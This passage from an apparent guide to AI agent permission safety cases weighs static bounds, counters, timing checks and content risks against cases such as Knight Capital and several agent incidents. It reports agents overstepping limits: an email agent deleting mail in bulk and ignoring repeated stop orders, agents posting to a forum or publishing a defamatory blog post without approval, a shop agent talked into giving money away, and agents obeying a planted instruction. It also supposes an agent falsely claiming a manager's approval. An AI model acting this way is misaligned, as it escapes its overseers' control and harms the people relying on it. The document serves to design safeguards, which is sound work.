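The reply is right about some of the cases. A rule that let the agent read the forum but not post would have prevented the leak of sensitive code. AISI could have allowed only downloads, which would have blocked the agent from submitting malicious code to GitHub. A list of approved websites might not have been enough, because GitHub also hosts a lot of software that an agent might need. In both cases the principal never wanted the agent to perform that kind of action, so blocking it would not have interfered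 with the agent's task.

For the reply to work in general, someone has to be able to write down the authorized scope precisely before the agent starts. Armesto and Kolb propose a way to do this, which they call a delegation envelope. It is the set of actions that the agent may take without asking, and an action a belongs to it only if it meets four conditions:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

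Here A is the set of actions available to the agent. An action meets condition σ if it fits the task, ε if it rests on acceptable evidence, π if it follows a permitted method, and ι if the agent has the authority to take it. The agent acts when an action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the edge, and passes the decision to someone else or does nothing when it is outside.

The paper's example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. It must use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it can hold a fare and draft a notification. It must hand over anything that involves international travel, a visa risk or a larger price increase.

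This is much better than "may rebook travel", and a gateway could check most of it mechanically. But some conditions can't be reduced to a number or a yes-or-no field. Armesto and Kolb accept that in many real envelopes, software will have to infer from ordinary language or a model's judgment whether a condition holds. They propose letting the agent act only when the estimated probability that all four conditions hold is high enough, with a higher threshold for more serious actions. The outcome then depends on how accurate the estimate is in each case, so a reviewer can no longer judge the rule just by reading it.

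They also point out that an institution may permit two steps individually but forbid the combination, such as the same person drafting and approving a payment instruction. Ruling out the combination requires a further condition on the whole sequence.

Armesto and Kolb say their method "relocates" ambiguity rather than removing it. An unanswered question becomes a visible gap in a document, where someone can decide what to do about it. That seems useful for a safety case, but the paper reports no experiments, and both authors are executives at a company that develops systems of this kind.

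The same exercise for the refund agent might look like this:

| What the shop means to allow | Can the gateway check it? |
|---|---|
| The refund is at most $50 | Yes, from the call itself |
| The refund is at most what the customer paid | Yes, if the order system supplies the price |
| The order belongs to the customer asking | Yes, if the login system supplies the identity |
| The item arrived broken or never arrived | Only with evidence that does not come from the agent |
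| The amount is fair for the damage | No, someone has to judge |

The first three conditions are easy to add to the rule, and they prevent the $50 refund on a $12 mug. The fourth is harder. The shop could require a reason code, but the agent would fill it in, and it would enter "damaged" if it believed a false story. A delivery company's record would be better evidence of a lost parcel, but it wouldn't help with a broken lamp. For the fifth, the shop could set fixed refunds, such as half the price for a scratch, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a scratch.

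Some evidence also suggests that people's sense of scope is hard to write down in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task they had set. Checking a request against the task is sensible, but a rule written before the task exists can't do it.

Even after a run, reviewers can disagree about whether the agent stayed within what the human approved. In one AuthorizationBench task, a performer asked the agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer and an AI judge both had the full record of the run, but the human thought the extra details were out of scope and the AI judge thought they were in scope. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs, but they were working from a list of forbidden actions that someone had written for each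 task beforehand.

So better rules can block the kinds of action the principal never wanted. They help much less when the gateway can't distinguish a wanted action from an unwanted one, such as a deserved $50 refund from an undeserved one.

The shop can find out how large this remaining gap is before launch by taking a few hundred old customer requests, working out the worst refund the policy would allow for each, and asking the manager who approved the policy whether they would approve that refund. Whenever the manager says no, the shop should either add a condition that the gateway can check or record the refund in the safety case as unwanted but permitted by the bounds.

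## Test for harm from volume

The shop's rule doesn't limit how many refunds the agent sends, so a reviewer has to work out what happens if it sends as many as it can. Reviewing sample refunds one at a time can miss this harm, because one undeserved $50 refund costs the shop little, and a manager might accept several a week.

### Worst-case exposure

Worst-case exposure is the most harm that could result if the agent used its permissions in the worst possible way. For an action that the agent can repeat, a simple estimate is:

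E = min(L × r × T, L × N)

Here L is the largest loss from one action, r is the fastest rate at which the agent can act, and T is the time until someone stops it. N is the number of times the agent can act before it runs out of things to act on.

For the refund agent, L is $50 and N is 200,000. At one refund per second, the shop loses $180,000 an hour. After about 56 hours the agent has refunded every order, and the loss stops at $10 million. If it started at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would finish before 2 a.m. on Monday.

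These figures assume that every order is worth at least $50 and that no customer deserves a refund, so the real loss would be lower. They are still the right place to start, because the case for static bounds is supposed to hold however badly the model behaves. The permission does limit the loss, but few shops could tolerate losing $10 million.

A reviewer should use the fastest rate of calls that the gateway and the payment provider will accept, not the agent's normal pace. An agent that usually spends a minute on each request may be able to send several calls at once, or write a script that makes calls in a loop.

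### Where the limit comes from

The $10 million limit comes from the payment provider's record of past refunds, not from the shop's permission rule. Without that record, the loss would grow until someone intervened.

The worst case therefore depends on the provider's exact terms. The provider in the working example refunds each order only once. Stripe's payment documentation, *Refund and cancel payments*, describes a looser rule under which a shop can issue several refunds on one payment, as long as they don't add up to more than the customer paid. Under that rule, the agent could refund a $400 order in eight steps of $50, and each would pass the gateway's check. If the average order were $120, the worst case would rise from $10 million to $24 million.

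An empty account might not stop the agent either. Stripe takes refunds from the shop's available balance. If the balance is too low, Stripe holds further card refunds as pending until there is enough money. Income from new sales could then go to customers the agent should never have refunded.

The working example has no such record for emails. The agent can email the same customer any number of times, so the exposure depends only on how fast it can send and how long it runs.

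### Why a limit on the total needs a counter

Suppose the shop decides it can afford to lose $2,000 in total, which is 40 refunds of $50. The gateway must allow the 40th refund and refuse the 41st, even if both requests meet every condition in the rule. A memoryless rule would allow both, so the gateway needs a counter.

The shop could lower the cap on each refund instead, but with 200,000 orders it would have to set the cap at one cent. It could also list 40 orders in advance, but then someone at the shop would already have chosen which orders to refund.

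Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes both kinds of limit for payment cards that a business issues. A limit per authorization applies to a single purchase, while a daily or monthly limit needs a running total. Stripe warns that this total can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds. An agent that made a $50 purchase every second could therefore exceed the limit by about $1,500 before the total caught up.

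Counters can also have bugs. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount to another agent.

For some actions, the amount used is also unknown until afterward. In a test in *Agent Contracts* (2026), the monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, the small pieces of text in which model use is measured, after it had used 56,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that this monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how many tokens it used. Refunds are easier to control because the request includes the amount. The gateway can add it to the total first and refuse the refund if the total would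 be too high.

### Several copies of an agent

A busy shop will probably run several copies of its agent. If each copy has its own $2,000 limit, ten copies can lose $20,000. They can't raise the $10 million limit, because they all depend on the same record at the payment provider, but they can reach it in under six hours instead of 56.

Stripe's card limits work in a similar way. A limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards, while a limit on a card covers only that card and any it replaces. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers both kinds of limit. A business that gave each agent a new card and set limits only on the cards would have no limit on its total spending.

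*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 and had its own rate limit. The company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure, meaning losses it could not recover by canceling or reselling. A price alert then briefly made every agent 100 times more likely to buy.

Every purchase was within the limits on individual agents, yet the company's total exposure exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. Exposure stayed within the tolerance with ten agents but reached 48 times the tolerance with 1,000. A shared ledger, which charged each purchase to one account before allowing it, kept exposure at about half the tolerance for every number of agents tested.

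The 48-fold figure is mostly arithmetic, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the tolerance at $250,000 while they added agents. Their evidence that copies tend to fail together is more informative. They examined recorded runs from AgentDojo in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same outside action. If one of a shop's ten copies acts on a forged email, the shop shouldn't assume that the other nine will keep working normally.

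The shared ledger let through only 14% of the purchases during the rush, and once the agents had used up the budget, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. The ledger also depended on recording each purchase's risk correctly. When it recorded half the true risk, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs.

A shared counter can also fail when two copies of an agent check it at the same moment. If $50 remains in the budget, both see enough money for a $50 refund, and both send one. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this situation with agents that passed work to several sub-agents at once. A simple counter overshot its limit in all 30 trials, while a counter with a lock, which makes each sub-agent wait its turn, never did. A four-line counter was enough for a single agent.

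Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that spent more on model use than their operators intended. In a typical case, an agent retries a failed step, at a few cents per attempt, until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. The reports come from public complaints about 21 software projects, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

### Knight Capital

The clearest example of harm from volume involved ordinary trading software, not AI. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

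Knight's software split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

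In July 2012, Knight installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it ran Power Peg without the counter and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It made nearly 1,500 trades a second, but each trade averaged only about 100 shares and a loss of $115, so a limit on the size of each order would have had to be extremely tight to prevent this.

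Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so later trades were probably more costly than earlier ones. The formula above accounts for this only if L is the loss from the worst trade, not a typical one.

Knight did have limits and monitoring, but none of them stopped the orders:

- It capped the price of customer orders at 9.5% from the market price. The cap didn't apply to these 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened, and it wouldn't have limited the number of trades anyway.
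- It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. No software connected this limit to the system that sent orders.
- Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but the tool sent no alerts, didn't display the limits, and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

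Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

The $2 million limit would probably have prevented almost all of the loss if it had blocked further orders. A reviewer who reads that a limit exists should therefore ask for a test in which the software reaches the limit and its next action is blocked.

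### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction in the process.

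The agent began deleting mail in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept running commands. One command included a note about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed every process on that machine.

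In the formula, T was the time Yue needed to notice the problem and reach her computer, and N was the number of messages in the inbox. The size of the inbox also caused the agent to lose the instruction. A trial with a small amount of data can miss a failure that happens only with a large amount.

Yue's instruction wasn't a permission bound, since the agent was able to delete mail without her approval. A defender of static bounds could fairly say that she should have withheld that ability. This would have protected her mail, but she would have had to delete the unwanted messages herself.

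### Project Vend

Harm from volume can also build up slowly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

Claudius lost money through many small decisions, each within its powers. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one employee pointed out that almost all of its customers worked at Anthropic, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

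A fixed rule could have prevented some of this, for example by making the checkout system refuse any price below cost. But the second phase of the experiment suggests that restricting one kind of generosity can lead to more of another. In Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), a second agent acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as Claudius.

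A limit on discounts alone would therefore have covered only part of the loss. To calculate its exposure, a shop has to add up the possible losses from every action that gives away money. If the refund agent could also issue store credit, its $50 limit on refunds would cover only one of two ways to lose money.

By the end of the second phase, the shop rarely had a losing week, which Anthropic credits largely to better tools, fixed procedures and clearer instructions. Its losses were also never very large, because Claudius had only a small stock and budget. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested a similar machine and got it to give away items for free. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, that machine ended a little over $1,000 in debt. An office experiment can absorb a loss of that size, so a total limit would have mattered much less there than at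 Knight.

### Floods of acceptable messages

So far, the harm has fallen mainly on the agent's principal. Volume can also harm third parties, even when they would welcome each message on its own.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had this problem with reports of security flaws. They used to receive many false reports written by AI, but these had practically disappeared by spring 2026. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, describes the new reports as "typically accurate and correct", though too long, and says the maintainers can't ignore them because some describe real vulnerabilities.

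Stenberg wrote that curl received more than one report a day in the first half of 2026, about twice the 2025 rate. During one week in October, about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email. Each report takes hours to days to process, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would give a small team 30 hours of work daily. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js report similar floods of reports, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

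The reports do improve curl, and in many cases a person chose to send them, so agents weren't acting alone. But this case shows why the formula can be misleading when the harm is other people's lost time. Maintainers can handle the first few reports each day, so those do no harm. Once reports arrive faster than people can process them, each new one adds to a backlog. The harm from one report therefore depends on how many others have arrived, including those from other senders.

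A recipient who asks for messages may still be unable to handle them. In October, curl joined a program in which Anthropic scans open-source software for flaws. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first email reported 45 vulnerabilities. In his November 14 update, he says the team had confirmed five of the vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs.

A limit on the number of messages doesn't limit their length, and longer messages can overload people too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes between more requests and more complex requests. An agent that tells people which benefits they can claim may increase the number of applications, while one that drafts complaints may make each letter longer.

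For the refund agent, the most obvious outsiders are the shop's customers. At one email per second, the agent could send one person 3,600 emails an hour, all of them polite and accurate. The shop can prevent this by counting emails to each customer, but its count would miss messages from other companies' agents, which the recipient is better placed to count. The curl project now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. This limit still wouldn't stop a thousand contributors from submitting one proposal each.

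## Test for harm from timing and order

A shop that limits the total its agent can refund still has to consider when each refund happens. Timing and order can cause harm in four ways, and each needs its own test:

- The agent acts at the wrong moment. A refund is correct in the morning, the bank flags the customer's card for fraud at noon, and the agent sends the refund at one o'clock.
- The agent acts in the wrong order. It refunds a lamp before the customer sends it back, and the lamp never arrives.
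- The agent relies on a stale approval. A manager approves a refund for a lost parcel on Monday, the parcel turns up on Tuesday, and the agent sends the refund on Wednesday.
- The agent fails to act. A customer returns a lamp and never gets the money.

The first three refunds can all be for $50 or less and go to the original card, so they pass the shop's rule. When the agent fails to act, there is no request for the rule to check.

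### Actions in the wrong order

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from software operations. An agent has to find out why a new release of a program failed. It is allowed to select a version that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route customer traffic to the selected version. Customers must never use unreviewed code. Routing the traffic meets this requirement if the agent has first recorded a review of the selected version, but violates it if the agent skipped the review.

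No memoryless rule can prevent this harm without also blocking safe actions. Selecting the unreviewed version is safe on its own, because no customer uses that version yet. Routing traffic is also safe on its own, because the traffic goes to the old, reviewed version. Selecting the unreviewed version and then routing traffic is forbidden. When the agent requests to route traffic, a memoryless rule receives the same input whether or not the agent has already selected the unreviewed version, so it must give the same answer in both cases. Allowing the request would permit the forbidden sequence, and refusing it would block a safe action.

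Zhu and Wang present this as a standard result. It holds however carefully someone words the rule, but the designer has two options. One is to give up something useful, for example by never letting the agent select unreviewed code, which is a sensible trade for many agents. The other is to give the check a record of past events. The record can be inside a tool, such as a routing tool that refuses any version without a review on file. The tool is then a runtime control, even though the permission rule stays memoryless.

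The review also has to be real. An agent that can write "reviewed" in the file could appear to follow the right order without anyone having read the code. Zhu and Wang's method therefore counts a required step as done only when there is evidence that a trusted component can check.

### A test on 96 cases

Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of cases to compare ways of checking an agent. The two cases in a pair had the same task, starting state and tools. In one, the agent's plan stayed within the approved task. In the other it drifted, for example by dropping a required step or using resources outside the task's scope. They replayed all 96 cases through six kinds of check, without a language model. Every check let all 48 harmless cases finish. Four of the checks gave these results on the 48 drifted cases:

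| Check | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless list of allowed actions | 4 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final result | 4 | 33 |
| Past actions and planned next steps | 37 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's full method | 48 | 0 |

The remaining cases in each row broke some other task requirement without reaching a forbidden state. The final inspection detected all 33 forbidden states, but only after the agent had acted.

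The history-aware check used the permitted sequences and all of the agent's past and planned actions. It still missed 11 cases, because a list of those actions doesn't contain the information needed to catch them. In five, the agent followed a permitted sequence but used resources outside its scope. In another five, it relied on an approval that predated a change in the policy or in the state of the system. In the last, it joined the results of separate subtasks without the evidence required for joining them.

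The proof is stronger evidence than the test. Zhu and Wang built the drifted cases to contain violations, so 33 out of 48 is not an estimate of how often real agents drift. The 48 pairs also have only 25 distinct structures. The history-aware check missed the 11 cases because Zhu and Wang deliberately withheld the relevant information from it, so their own method's perfect score mainly confirms that it works as designed.

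The method also requires a lot from the principal, who must approve a structured description of the task, including its permitted sequences and forbidden states. An instruction such as "Sort out this customer's complaint" is not enough. When subtasks run side by side, the checker must consider every order in which their steps could run. Two subtasks of four steps each can interleave in 70 orders, and three can interleave in 34,650. The prototype can approve at most 256 orders.

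### The sell order in the Flash Crash

A rule that uses current information can still lead to action at the wrong moment if that information is the wrong kind. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then quickly recovered much of the loss. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published joint findings that September, available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

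According to the joint report's summary, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a mutual fund company began a large sale at 2:32 p.m., when markets were already unusually volatile. It wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. The company chose a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. A sale of that size would usually take five hours, according to a *New York Times* article that Posner cites in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*.

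Unlike Knight Capital's software, this program did what its owner had chosen. But volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the E-minis and began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, so volume rose without a matching rise in lasting buyers. At a 9% target, 27,000 contracts of trading would require the program to sell more than 2,400 further contracts. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* describes the result as a loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

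CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the order's importance the day after the report appeared, noting that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the seller, Waddell & Reed, accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The program also sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Waddell & Reed defended itself similarly in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

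Other explanations put the weight elsewhere:

- The slides *The Flash Crash*, based on the exchange's trading records, attribute the fall to a brief but large imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause it, since they traded as they had on the three previous days.
- A journal article also titled *The Flash Crash* suggests that traders stopped doing the deals that normally keep prices aligned across markets, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one place.
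- In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders and canceling them.

CME Group's percentages probably understate the order's effect, because contracts that firms resold to each other inflated the total volume, while Waddell & Reed sold without buying back. But the sales during the recovery make it hard to treat the order as the only cause. The joint report's general lesson, as quoted by the SEC Historical Society, is only that automated execution of a large sell order "can trigger extreme price movements" in stressed markets, especially if the execution ignores price.

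No fall in price, however large, would have made the program wait, and a reviewer can identify that flaw without settling this dispute. A cap on the size of each order wouldn't have helped, because the orders were already relatively small, according to CME Group. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's automatic controls paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to supply new orders.

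### Approvals that go stale

An approval depends on facts that may change before the agent acts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites a case from OWASP's risk guidance. An agent gets approval for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent makes the purchase on the old approval. OWASP calls this "Workflow Authorization Drift".

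In that case the agent's permissions changed. Shajari also gives an example in which they stay the same. A trading agent is allowed to place orders of up to $10,000. It prepares an $8,000 order, which needs clearance under the firm's compliance policy. The order is cleared, but the firm withdraws the clearance while the order waits in a queue. A check against the agent's standing permissions would still let the order through because it is within the $10,000 limit.

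Shajari's remedy attaches version numbers to approvals. An authority counter goes up whenever the agent's overall authority changes, and an approval counter goes up when the facts behind particular approvals change. Each approval carries the numbers that were current when the system issued it, and the program that places the order compares them with the latest ones. For the $8,000 order, the authority counter stays the same but the approval counter goes up, so the program rejects the order.

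The prototype has only the authority counter. In tests with a simulated broker, its gateway rejected orders approved under an earlier authority number, but it would not catch the $8,000 order. Both counters also depend on a person or system reporting the change. If the compliance department withdraws its clearance by telephone and nobody updates the system, the numbers still match.

### The gap between checking and acting

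Even a fresh check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the gateway checks a card, a fraud alert arrives one second later, and the payment provider sends the refund one second after that. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It also caused the overspending in the previous section, where two copies of an agent both spent the last $50 of a budget.

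Checking later shortens the gap, but to close it, the system has to check the conditions and carry out the action in a single step that no other change can interrupt. In Zhu and Wang's design, the gateway reserves an action when it approves it, then compares the versions again at the moment of execution. Any relevant change in between cancels the reservation. Their safety proof assumes that this last step is indivisible.

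A shop that uses an outside payment provider can do this only if the provider accepts conditional instructions, such as "refund this order only if the card has no fraud alert". Otherwise, a short gap remains between the check and the refund. The safety case should include the gap's maximum length and what a mistake during it would cost. A two-second gap may be acceptable for a $50 refund, but it would matter more if hundreds of refunds were queued.

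### Permissions that depend on current conditions

Shajari's larger proposal is to make an agent's authority depend on the evidence that currently supports it. The principal sets a ceiling in advance, and the agent's authority at any moment can be lower than the ceiling but never higher. The evidence that counts at time t is:

E*ₜ = {e ∈ Eₜ : Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)}

Here Eₜ is all the available evidence and Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A piece of evidence e must be valid (for example, genuine and unexpired) and apply to the current conditions.

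Suppose a firm has tested its trading agent only in calm markets. When prices start swinging wildly, the test results are still valid for calm markets, but they don't show that the agent can trade safely now. The firm's policy could then lower the agent's limits, require a human to approve each trade, or let it only make recommendations. The agent itself hasn't changed, and it can regain its authority when the market calms down.

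If the shop tested the refund agent on ordinary complaints and then has to recall a dangerous charger, the agent will face many requests unlike the ones in the test. The shop could likewise lower the agent's limit from $50 to $20 until it has tested the agent on recall requests.

This would catch many changes that a fixed rule misses, but only if someone has worked out which conditions the evidence depends on. Shajari says that finding missing dependencies and detecting unknown changes are still research problems, and the prototype covers only trading. The fixed ceiling therefore remains important, because it limits what the agent can do even if the system fails to detect that conditions have changed.

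### Failure to act

Permissions can forbid an agent from acting but can't require it to act. An agent that does nothing complies with every permission rule, and its worst-case exposure under the formula in the previous section is zero because the formula counts only actions. Yet doing nothing can harm customers who are waiting for refunds.

An agent can also cause harm by omission while it is busy. Suppose three customers write that the same model of charger overheated. The agent refunds each of them but tells nobody at the shop, which keeps selling the charger. Every action the agent took was permitted and correct, and the harm comes from its failure to warn the shop.

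Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. If an agent violates a safety property, it first does so at a specific moment, and a monitor may be able to block that action. There is no such moment for a liveness property, such as a requirement that the agent eventually send a customer's refund, because the agent could always still send it later.

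If the shop promises refunds within 14 days of a return, a program can use that deadline to find every overdue refund on day 15. But a gateway that only allows or refuses requests can't send those refunds, so another program or an employee has to.

Zhu and Wang's method prevents the agent from closing a task while required steps are missing, but they say it doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task. With this method, the shop's agent couldn't mark a return as resolved without refunding it, though it could leave the case open forever.

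Some controls make omissions more likely. If the gateway refuses every refund when it can't reach the fraud-alert service, an outage of that service stops all refunds. This is probably right for a shop, where a day's delay usually does less harm than paying the wrong person, but it could be wrong for an agent that passes on medical alarms. A reviewer should ask what happens when each check refuses a legitimate action, and who finds out.

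### Trying this on the refund agent

The shop can test all four problems in a copy of its system, using made-up orders:

| Situation | Information needed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's return hasn't arrived | The warehouse's record | Request the refund before recording the arrival. The gateway should refuse it. |
| The bank has flagged the card | The card's current status | Raise the alert while the refund is waiting in the queue. The refund should not go out. |
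| A lost parcel turns up after a manager approves the refund | The delivery company's record | Mark the parcel as delivered after the approval. The approval should lapse. |
| The agent never refunds an accepted return | A list of returns and deadlines | Switch the agent off and move the clock forward 15 days. An employee should get an alert. |

With its present rule, the refund agent would fail all four tests.

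The shop can't require a return before every refund, because a customer can't send back a parcel that never arrived. If the delivery company's record shows that the parcel arrived, the gateway should wait for the return or pass the case to an employee, whatever reason the agent gives for the refund.

When there is a fraud alert, the cardholder may already have asked the bank to reverse the payment, and a refund would then return the money twice. The shop should test raising the alert before the agent requests the refund, while the request is in the queue, and just after the gateway passes it to the payment provider. The gateway can stop the refund in the first two cases. In the third it is probably too late, and the shop needs to know whether the provider can still cancel the refund.

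## Test for harm from content

The shop permits its agent to email customers. The message is a free-form field, a part of the action that the agent fills as it likes. The permission therefore covers every message the agent could write, and nobody at the shop has read any of them.

If an agent writes a 100-word email and has only two choices for each word, it can write 2¹⁰⁰ different emails, or about 10³⁰. Now suppose it can only fill in a template: "We have refunded [amount] for order [number]. The money should arrive by [date]." With 5,000 amounts, 200,000 orders and ten dates, the template allows 10 billion emails, but a reviewer can check all of them by reading two sentences and the range of each field. A reviewer can't check free-form emails this way, because changing "is" to "isn't" can reverse the meaning of a message.

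### What a message can do

Text from the refund agent could do harm in several ways:

- It could be false. The agent tells a customer that the shop has sent a refund when it hasn't.
- It could defame someone. The agent tells a customer that a named courier stole the parcel.
- It could leak data, such as another customer's address.
- It could contain bad advice that a person follows. The agent tells the owner of an overheating charger to keep using it.
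- It could contain instructions that another AI system obeys. A customer's AI assistant reads the agent's email and pays a fake invoice that it links to.

The text alone may not show which kind of harm has occurred. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on internal company posts, about Muse, Meta's consumer agent. One Meta employee used Muse for news about tides and fishing weather. In one of these chats it included two bank balances, though he had never discussed banking with it. He feared that the balances were someone else's, but Muse had also sent people made-up information about purchases. A leaked balance and an invented one look the same in a message but need different fixes.

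### Effects through other people's permissions

An agent's words can also cause effects that the agent has no permission to produce, if a reader with wider permissions acts on what the agent wrote. This happened at Meta in early 2026. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it.

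An engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee then followed the inaccurate advice. For almost two hours, employees could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

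Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". A footer identified the post as a bot's, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. The spokesperson added that other checks by the engineer who acted on the advice would have prevented the incident. This seems a fair account of the agent's permissions, but the case also shows that an agent can contribute to a serious incident without touching any system except a forum.

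A rule against posting would have kept the answer off the forum, but it wouldn't have made the advice correct. The engineer who requested the analysis could still have read the incorrect advice privately and passed it on.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) suggests why a footer may not be enough. People often signal when they are unsure, while AI systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds. A colleague who signs off on a change bears responsibility for it, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organization has decided who is. This is an argument rather than an experiment, so it can't establish why the Meta employee trusted the post.

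A reviewer should therefore list every person and program that reads the agent's output, and what each can do. Suppose the shop lets the refund agent message its accounts staff, who can send refunds of any size. The agent could falsely tell them that a manager has approved a $5,000 refund, and a trusting employee might send it. The message is permitted, so the gateway would pass it, and the $50 limit would not stop the refund. To prevent this, staff can confirm each approval in a system that the agent can't write to.

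### The matplotlib blog post

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The account, which ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

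In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the 1,100-word post defamatory and reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator said the agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts and had instructions to blog often, and that nobody reviewed the post before it was published. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

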